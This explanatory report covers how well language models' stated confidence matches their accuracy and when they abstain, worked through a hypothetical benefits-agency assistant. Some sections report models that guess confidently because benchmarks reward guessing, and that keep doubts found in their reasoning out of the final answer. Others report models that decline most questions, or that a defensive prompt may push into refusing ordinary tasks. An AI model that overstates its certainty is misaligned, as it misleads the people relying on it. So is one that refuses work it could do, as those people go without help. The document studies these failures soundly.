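ECE = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |confidence − accuracy|

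ECE = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.019

The assistant's stated confidence is off by less than two percentage points on average, which a vendor could truthfully advertise. But 28 of the 80 errors are in the most confident band, as many as in the least confident band, because the most confident band has seven times as many cases. Better calibration wouldn't remove these errors, since an assistant that correctly stated 96% confidence for these cases would still get 28 wrong. The band also fails the agency's requirement of at most 2% errors among cases marked "high confidence", because its error rate is 4%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to correct confidence figures, warns that better calibration may increase users' trust in outputs that can still be wrong.

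The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bands. Each case counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The statistician subtracts the stated confidence, squares the difference and averages over all cases, so a lower score is better. A right answer at 97% adds 0.0009 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.94. The benefits assistant's score is 0.069.

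If an answer has a probability p of being right and the system states q, its expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term disappears only when q equals p, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The first term shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a model can also get a better Brier score by being right more often. A model with a better Brier score than another therefore isn't necessarily better calibrated.

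### What an average hides

An assistant that stated 92% confidence for every recommendation would have a calibration error of zero, because 920 of the 1,000 are right. But its stated confidence would be useless for choosing cases to check. Any 100 cases would contain 8 errors on average, whereas the 100 cases that the three-band assistant puts at 80% contain 28.

This difference barely changes the Brier score (0.074 against 0.069). It shows more clearly in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An assistant that always states 92% gets an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and one that uses the three bands gets 0.71.

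Averages can also hide miscalibration within groups of applicants. Suppose the 200 cases at 90% consist of 100 with payslips from a payroll system, where the assistant is right 96% of the time, and 100 with photographed payslips, where it is right 80% of the time. Together they contain 24 errors, so accuracy across the band is 88%, only two points below the stated confidence. But that confidence is six points too low for the first group and ten points too high for the second. If the statistician scores the two groups separately, the ECE for the whole week rises from 0.019 to 0.031. Narrower confidence bands would not reveal this, because all 200 cases have the same stated confidence, so someone has to think of separating the cases by type of payslip.

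In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten bands of equal width and warn that ECE is sensitive to the choice of bands. Suppose a system states 95% confidence on 100 questions and gets 90 right, then states 91% on another 100 and gets 96 right. Both sets fall into the band from 90% to 100%, where average confidence and average accuracy are both 93%, so the measured error is zero. If each set had its own band, the error would be 0.05. Kadavath and colleagues instead put equal numbers of answers in each band, so ECE figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

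### Four ways to get a confidence figure

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software can read the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This takes almost no extra computation and works well for single-token answers, such as "grant" or "refuse". But many commercial vendors don't release these probabilities. In longer answers, they also depend on wording, because the probability of one answer is split among its phrasings, such as "refuse" and "the claim should be refused".

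Another weakness of token probabilities is that they are inflated in models that reason before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. When Damani and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of answers to questions like those in training, the ECE was a poor 0.36, but the AUROC of 0.72 was the best of all the methods they compared on that task. Although the probabilities were far too high, they ranked correct answers above wrong ones often enough to be useful, and an agency with enough reviewed cases can correct probabilities like these.

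The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any product and adds only a few tokens. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the reply may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. The numbers can also be coarse. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers to trivia questions in two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%.

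A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If the assistant recommends refusal in eight runs out of ten, its confidence is 80%. This method requires no access to the model's internals, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. The method also misses errors that the model makes consistently. An assistant that reads a two-month payslip total as monthly income in all ten runs will appear completely certain. Rewording the question between runs may expose some answers that change with the wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that answers from the chat version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, depended more on phrasing than answers from the version without chat training.

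Finally, developers can train a separate predictor on past cases whose outcomes they know. It may be a second language model or a simple formula applied to the first model's internal state. It can be very accurate on familiar cases, but it needs labelled examples, and few of those are errors. If the agency fully reviews 500 recommendations, the predictor will have only about 40 errors to learn from. Yoon and colleagues add that the predictor may need retraining whenever the underlying model changes.

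### What the early studies found

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to the lettered options were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size, but got significantly worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The models could also estimate whether an answer they had just written was true, although they tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were.

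Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then use *post-training* to turn it into a helpful assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Size still seemed to help calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on questions from US medical licensing exams, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

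Kadavath and colleagues found that post-trained models became fairly well calibrated after a simple correction. The software divides the model's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer ranks first. This may still work if the agency can see the scores, but buyers of commercial models now often can't, so recent studies mostly test the confidence levels that models state. Developers have also started training models to reason at length, which was not part of these early studies.

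### How well recent models do

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but nearly all were underconfident on school-level science and reading questions. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also had to state the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years of the truth, which researchers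 can check against official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34% on average, but the true probability was under 10%.

People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical: confidence is a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If so, the benefits assistant will tend to be too cautious about plain salaries and too confident about complicated households, where mistakes are more likely.

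ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, some as recent as early 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options. Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. A buyer therefore can't assume that a new model is well calibrated.

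The smaller differences in this test deserve less weight. The human comparison was a single volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer scored 0.105, about the same as the two best models. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models tended to state 25% confidence on these but were right far more often, so the questions were probably easier to guess than intended. Vendors have released newer models since both studies, and neither study used anything like a benefits file.

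### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others. For mathematics and code, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that models trained this way can end up giving most of their probability to a single output.

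*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. During training, the model's average confidence on competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but its calibration error, counting only the confidence bands where the model was overconfident, still grew from 0.31 to 0.36.

Damani and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other question sets as well.

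| Training | ECE on the trained task | Average ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separately trained predictor | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The abstract of their paper states that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on the trained task the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. This improvement means little, because the model was right 63% of the time and would get an ECE of 0.37 by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with that. The training made the model right more often, but its stated confidence carried no information about which answers were wrong.

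The method in the last row subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. The model gets 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, stating p as its confidence gives the model an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the expected reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. In theory, rewarding calibration this way does not reduce accuracy, and in this experiment accuracy fell by only about one point.

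Ma and colleagues found a larger trade-off between accuracy and calibration. They show mathematically that when an overconfident model is trained, the changes that raise accuracy oppose those that reduce calibration error. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible end point of training, while Ma and colleagues analyse the steps towards it. To address the conflict, they reward the reasoning and the confidence figure separately. On five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers can evidently train for calibration, at least in small models, but the gains shrink on unfamiliar tasks.

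### Whether longer reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues compared six models that reason at length with counterparts that don't, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.129 and a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 had 0.042, although both were right about 72% of the time. The count of 33 may be slightly off because the paper gives identical results, to three decimal places, for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error.

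*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on statements from climate reports rose from 6% to 21% as its reasoning allowance grew from 0 to 384 tokens. But the model had to estimate how confident experts were in each statement, which is a different task from judging its own answers.

The amount of reasoning may also affect calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that a short chain of reasoning catches slips and a long one sometimes lets the model correct a wrong first answer. Calibration is worst in between, when the model has settled on an answer without properly testing it. The results for GPT-5 from ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't show this dip in calibration, but they covered only three levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117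 at standard effort, and was 0.121 at high effort. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), longer chains were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, perhaps because models reason longest about the hardest questions.

Whether confidence matches accuracy also depends on where the confidence figure comes from. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by the agreement among 50 answers to each question. Base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but on mathematics problems they were poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but made up well under 100% of the answers, so agreement understated their accuracy. If the agency switches on a reasoning mode, it has to measure calibration again for the confidence figure that caseworkers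 see.

### When the applicants change

Calibration depends on the cases a system handles as well as on the system itself. The middle band discussed earlier contains 100 payroll documents and 100 photographs. If the agency launches a phone app and the band shifts to 50 payroll documents and 150 photographs, its accuracy falls from 88% to 84%. The gap between accuracy and the stated 90% confidence grows from 2 to 6 percentage points, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

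Calibration can become much worse on entirely unfamiliar cases. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict which trivia questions it could answer. In arithmetic and code, its predictions still helped to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but they were poorly calibrated. Damani and colleagues tested a separately trained predictor that had more than three times the calibration error on new tasks. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that two earlier language models were calibrated on data like their training data. They tested the models separately on unfamiliar data because good calibration in one setting doesn't guarantee it in the other.

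To notice such a change, the agency has to review a random sample from every band, including the most confident one. In the lowest band, 100 reviewed cases are enough for the 8-point gap between 80% and 72% to equal two standard deviations. The 1-point gap in the top band reaches that threshold only after nearly 1,200 cases, or about 12 weeks of the caseworkers' entire capacity for thorough checks. A small sample can reveal that the top band has become much worse, but it can't confirm a claim of 97% to within a point.

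Data that is easier to collect can mislead. Appeals reveal wrong refusals but hardly any wrong grants, because few people appeal against decisions in their favour. If caseworkers check low-confidence cases most carefully, their corrections will also make the top confidence band seem more accurate than it is. The agency can still use warning signs that need no review, such as a sudden change in the share of photographs or in the number of cases per band. Even without such signs, it should measure again after a new model version or a change in the benefit rules. The most dangerous change may produce no warning sign, because the assistant could misread an unfamiliar kind of document and still state 97% confidence.

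### Text with no single right answer

All these measures assume that an answer is either right or wrong. A two-page summary of an applicant's circumstances can be mostly right, with one wrong date and a misleading emphasis, and it's unclear what "90% confident" would then mean.

One approach is to divide the text into claims and give each its own probability. If a summary contains ten claims and each has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that the whole summary is correct lies between 80% and 98%, depending on how the errors cluster. A misread income, for example, may make four claims wrong at once. Claims also differ in importance, and a wrong postcode matters less than a wrong income. Somebody also has to decide which claims are true. Using another language model as the judge is cheap, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that such judges are badly overconfident when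 their confidence is measured from token probabilities.

Nakkiran and colleagues develop the other approach, which assigns the probability to an answer's meaning. A second model groups the 50 sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated in this sense, while post-trained models were often overconfident. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes correcting this during training by rewarding a model when agreement in meaning coincides with correct answers. Both approaches work best when an answer can be reduced to something short. For example, it is unclear whether two longer summaries that agree on the income but differ on the number of children belong in the same group.

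For the benefits agency, the objection applies to the summary but hardly to the recommendation. A recommendation to refuse is right or wrong under the rules, and a single statement such as "monthly income is 1,940 euros" is also right or wrong. The assistant can give a percentage confidence for each, but not for the summary as a whole.

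## Deciding when the system should abstain and how it should say it is unsure

A percentage beside a recommendation changes nothing unless someone decides how a case at 80% should be handled differently from one at 97%. The benefits assistant could recommend a decision in every case and leave the caseworker to weigh the percentage. Or it could abstain on doubtful applications and defer them to her, so that she starts from the documents instead of its conclusion. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose caseworkers follow every recommendation and decide every deferred case correctly. Real caseworkers miss errors, so the gains from deferral calculated here are upper limits.

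### The trade between coverage and error

In what statisticians call *selective prediction*, a system answers only when it is confident enough. Coverage (the share of cases it answers) and the error rate among those answers describe the result. The assistant's three confidence bands allow a choice between answering and abstaining.

| Cases deferred | Coverage | Errors among the answers | Error rate |
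|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 8.0% |
| The 100 at 80% confidence | 90% | 52 | 5.8% |
| The 300 at 80% or 90% confidence | 70% | 28 | 4.0% |

The first 100 deferrals remove 28 errors, but the next 200 remove only 24. Further deferrals don't lower the error rate, because the remaining 700 cases all have the same stated confidence. The assistant would have to choose which of them to defer at random, and about 4% of the rest would still be wrong. It can't meet the agency's 2% limit until the confidence figure separates these cases better.

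A vendor can also raise the advertised accuracy just by lowering coverage. This assistant is 96% accurate on the cases it answers if it defers 300, and 92% accurate if it defers none, so a buyer should always ask for both accuracy and coverage.

### What an error, a review and a delay cost

C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The machine should answer only when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of rejecting the case. For the benefits agency, let p be the probability that a recommendation is right, W the cost of a wrong decision, R the cost of a review and D the cost of the delay. The assistant should answer when

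(1 − p) × W < R + D, or p > 1 − (R + D) / W

Suppose a wrong decision costs 500 euros on average, a review takes 35 euros of staff time, and the delay costs the applicant 20 euros. The threshold is then 1 − 55/500, or 89%. The 80% band falls below it. The 90% band seems to pass, but its measured accuracy is only 88%, so the assistant should defer those 200 applications a week too.

Errors and reviews together would cost 40,000 euros a week with no deferrals, 31,500 with 100, 30,500 with 300 and 55,000 if the assistant deferred everything. The small advantage of 300 over 100 disappears once the agency counts the queue. Its staff can thoroughly check only 100 cases a week, so deferring 300 would add 200 people to the queue each week. After ten weeks, 2,000 people would be waiting, the last of them for another 20 weeks, which costs far more than 20 euros each. With its present staff, the agency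 should defer 100.

The agency also needs different thresholds for refusals and grants. If a wrong refusal costs 1,000 euros and a wrong grant 250, the formula gives 94.5% for refusals and 78% for grants. Delay matters more for grants, because most of the people waiting qualify for the money, and this lowers the threshold for grants further.

### Why models guess

A threshold is useful only if the model follows it, and many models answer when they have almost no chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

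The first step concerns base models. A model that has learned which texts are probable can double as a classifier: anyone can treat a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generated error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − miscalibration

If the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are small for questions with many possible wrong answers. Some facts follow no pattern, so no classifier can judge them well. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should therefore get at least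 about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

Post-training could correct this by teaching the model to answer "I don't know", but the paper argues that the usual tests discourage that answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language post about the paper, compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a blank guarantees zero and a wild guess may be right. A guessed birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which still beats abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstention and one gives partial credit.

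*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy.

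### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

The proposed remedy is to tell the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 means a penalty of 3, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which contradicts its own formula. The 2026 version gives 3.) At t = 0.75, answering with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. This is Chow's rule in different units, and the agency's threshold of 89% corresponds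 to a penalty of about 8.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the choice between two versions of a system, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The more cautious version answered each SimpleQA question twice, had the same model compare the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. With ordinary questions, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. But with a penalty of 1 per error, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

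When the questions included the scoring rule, the cautious version scored higher at every penalty, including zero, where it picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the cautious version's extra step, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### Objections, and what has changed since

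The theory of base models rests on a simplified idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, a fact is whatever belongs to the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 proof defines errors more freely, but assumes training data without mistakes. These simplifications affect predictions of how often a base model errs, but not the argument about grading.

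Human preferences, as well as benchmarks, push models to sound certain. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), examined the preference ratings that developers use in post-training and found that raters were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Customers may share that bias. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) that people would abandon a chatbot that declined to answer 30% of their questions. His objection is strongest for consumer products. A benefits agency has more reason to buy a system that abstains, because it is, or should be, responsible for its own errors.

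Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well under stated penalties and still guess in ordinary use. Even when a threshold is stated, models may not follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. As its title suggests, a model may abstain often without abstaining in the right cases for the threshold it was given.

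Some scoring now discourages guessing. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, published AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged for an abstention. It added the test to its main index in January 2026, which matters because developers advertise their position in that index. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify the size of these differences, which is needed to set a confidence threshold for abstaining.

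### How well current models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest early test of whether models abstain when they should, covering 20 models and more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others omit essential information. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for long reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and the models often invented the missing information.

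The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but don't abstain. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when to abstain helped. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the automatic judge that classified their answers agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

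Newer models abstain far more, at least in some tests. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked five of them 1,800 multiple-choice questions on finance, covering January to September 2026, three times each. One version of the test gave four options, and the other added a fifth, "I don't know". The last two columns of the table show the published results after penalties of 1 and 3, in points per 100 questions. The models weren't told about any penalty.

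| Model | Right when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Right when it answered | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 6 | −3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | 2 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 2 | −33 |

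GPT-6 Astra is almost never wrong when it answers, but it answers fewer than 4 questions in 100. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it is the only one of the five models that clearly beats a program that always abstains. With a penalty of 1, it is too cautious, because it would have earned about 8 points by answering everything, more than twice what it got. None of the five models is best at both penalties.

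A model's abstention rate in one test also predicts little about its rate in another. GPT-5.6 Sol, which abstained on 87% of the finance questions, abstained on 0.2% of the questions in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention across the eight models tested ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The test then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response. Abstention rose by just 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The differences between models therefore seem to reflect mostly how readily each model abstains in general, and much less whether it detected that the answer was missing.

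Instructions can greatly change how readily a model abstains. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models that control robots, a defensive prompt raised average abstention from about 12% to 82% for GPT 5.4 Mini and from 19% to 92% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. A buyer also needs to know how such a prompt affects ordinary tasks, because an instruction that makes a robot decline impossible tasks may make it decline ordinary ones too.

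*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two small open models, each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama described 30% falsely and Gemma 59%, because Llama abstained on most of the subjects it didn't know. But three other models, including GPT-5 Mini, declined to answer about half of all questions or more. A benefits assistant that abstained this often would defer 500 cases a week to people who can check 100.

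### Conformal prediction, step by step

Because when a model abstains is so variable, the agency may prefer to set the cut-off outside the model. *Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds a margin of error to any system's output, based on that system's past errors. For example, the agency might want a range for each applicant's monthly income that misses the true figure at most 10% of the time.

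1. Caseworkers establish the true income in 500 randomly chosen recent applications that nobody used to train the assistant. These are the calibration cases.
2. A statistician gives each case a score that is higher the further off the assistant was. Here, the score is the difference in euros between its figure and the true one.
3. She sorts the 500 scores from smallest to largest and computes (500 + 1) × 0.9 = 450.9, which she rounds up to 451. The 451st smallest score is the cut-off. Suppose it is 120 euros.
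4. For every new application, the software reports the assistant's figure plus or minus 120 euros.

If the income limit is 1,800 euros and the assistant reads an income of 1,940, the range is 1,820 to 2,060. All of it lies above the limit, so the assistant can recommend refusal. If it reads 1,880, the range is 1,760 to 2,000, which includes the limit, so the assistant should defer the case.

The method works because, if the new application is the same kind of case as the 500 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in a joint ranking. Its chance of being among the 451 smallest is therefore 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds even for a poor assistant, though its ranges will be wider.

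The range is guaranteed to contain the true income at least 90% of the time, averaged over random draws of the 500 calibration cases and the new case. Statisticians also call this rate coverage, but it is unrelated to how many cases the system answers. The guarantee requires the 501 cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.

The 90% guarantee is an average over calibration sets and applicants. With 500 calibration cases, the share of ranges that contain the truth typically varies by about 1.3 points from one set to another, so an unlucky set can lower it to 88%. The guarantee also does not apply to each applicant or group. If 90% of applicants are salaried and their ranges are right 94% of the time, the average is still 90% when the ranges for self-employed people are right only 54% of the time. The agency can calibrate the groups separately, but with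 only 50 self-employed cases, the true rate for that group will vary by about 4 points from one calibration set to another.

The guarantee also lapses when the population changes. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate falls to 82%, and the software won't indicate the drop. Nor does the guarantee apply to the answered cases alone. If the assistant defers 300 of 1,000 cases, all of the roughly 100 wrong ranges could be among the 700 it answers, an error rate of 14%.

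Conformal prediction can also return a set of possible answers, such as "grant or refuse", instead of a range. Allowing a 10% error rate would be pointless for the benefits recommendation, though, because the assistant's single recommendation is already right 92% of the time.

### Abstentions that name the missing evidence

A caseworker who receives a deferred case still needs to know what to do with it. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the system tells people how to find reliable information themselves. *TRACE*, the July 2026 schema behind the flood-rescue example, similarly requires a record with a "defer" verdict to name the missing evidence, ideally whatever would reduce the uncertainty most. A separate field describes how to repair the claim. An entry for a benefit application could read: "Deferred. March payslip unreadable. Grant if it shows less than 1,800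 euros, otherwise refuse."

The schema also limits what other software may do with such a record. The software must withhold the action if the record is incomplete or unreadable, or if its decisive evidence is unavailable. The verdict does not authorise any action, so a program that reads "defer" decides under its own written policy whether to hold the case, then adds that decision to the record. As in the rescue boat example, a record could justify requesting more evidence, in this case a new payslip, but not sending the refusal letter. When the payslip arrives, the correction is added as a new revision, and the original deferral remains visible.

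The flood case is presented only as an illustration. The agency could easily find out whether such records help by counting how often the requested document settled the case. If new payslips rarely change anything, the requests only make applicants wait. The rule about withholding action also needs care in a benefits office, because holding a case can harm an applicant who can't pay her rent. She may need a provisional payment while the office waits for the evidence.

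### How people react to stated uncertainty

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, explain why a system should state what it doesn't know as well as give reasons for its output. They imagine a military image classifier that is shown a camouflage pattern missing from its training data. Its explanation may be meaningless, so an analyst who sees only that could be misled, but if the system warns her that the image is unfamiliar, she knows to disregard the result. They also note that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" for gaps in knowledge and "chance" for natural variation. The assistant could follow that usage by saying it is "not sure whether this payslip covers one month or two" but that there is "a 30% chance that her hours will fall". The paper is a perspective article, so experiments would need to test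 whether such wording helps.

In an early experiment, described in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Most of the gain seemed to come from participants following fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

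In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked about 300 participants to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, which had no deliberate hedges. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no better. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates came closer to its accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

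An AI system can express too much uncertainty as well as too little. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Zhengtao Xu and colleagues had 156 people play a word-guessing game with an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust and the best performance. A word game has little in common with a benefits decision, so the result is better evidence that a middle level can work best than of where that level lies for a caseworker.

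Research on official statistics suggests how to present the figures. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. Words are also ambiguous. When David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from climate reports, readers took phrases such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Adding the numbers next to the words narrowed the gap. The agency's assistant could therefore print "fairly sure (about 9 in 10 such cases are right)".

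### Disclaimers, decimals and hedges that protect the vendor

In Kim's experiment, the hedge was useful because participants could act on it. Caseworkers can't act on a blanket disclaimer. If the agency defers 100 cases and prints "please verify" on the other 900, caseworkers will soon ignore the phrase. The agency can test a warning by comparing error rates with and without it. If the rates are the same, the warning carries no information, and the agency should remove it.

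Figures can also mislead by being too precise. The lowest confidence band was right in 72 of 100 reviewed cases, a sample so small that the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 63% to 81%. The agency therefore knows only that the band is right "about 7 in 10" times. Showing "71.8%" on a screen may lead a caseworker to treat it as different from 74.3%, although the sample is too small to support that distinction.

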